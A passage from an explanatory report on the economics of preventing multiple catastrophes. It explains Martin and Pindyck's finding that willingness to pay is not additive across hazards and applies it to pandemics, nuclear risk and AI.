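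### Why the prices don't add up

Even with one reliable scale, a government couldn't judge each hazard separately and then pay for every measure that passed. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show why, using two future catastrophes that would each halve consumption. If both are coming, people would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent either one. They would give up 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%, because the first sacrifice leaves them poorer and makes the next one more painful.

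Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35%. Preventing each one passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. Martin and Pindyck calculate welfare as −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later), so a figure closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
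| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one and accept the other. Once people have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

Other dangers can also make a measure more valuable. People would pay 33% to prevent one of the two catastrophes if it were the only one coming, but 40% if the other were coming too, because they would expect to be poorer and a further fall in consumption would hurt them more. Estimates of the value of preventing an epidemic, a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe may therefore be too low if they ignore other dangers.

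It is also unsafe to deal with the worst danger first and then work down the list. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which preventing the first has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost. If society could prevent only one, it should choose that one, but if it can prevent any combination, the best plan is to prevent the other two and leave the first.

Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real dangers, using rough figures. People would give up 15.9% of consumption to prevent catastrophic viruses, 8.6% for nuclear terrorism, 4.8% for a climate catastrophe, and similar or smaller shares for bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The seven shares add up to 46%, but people would give up only 34% to prevent all seven dangers. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent all but the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With stronger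 aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck stress that these numbers are mostly illustrative. Their list does not include AI or nuclear war between states.

A government can judge the cost of a small project separately from other costs. Sensors on American silos, for example, would cost about $19 million a year, which is too little to affect what the country can afford elsewhere. The government can't judge the large entries in the first table this way, because paying for one would change how much people could bear to pay for the others. Together, the 28% for an epidemic, 24% for a mistaken launch and 15.8% for AI would take 68% of consumption in a pandemic year.
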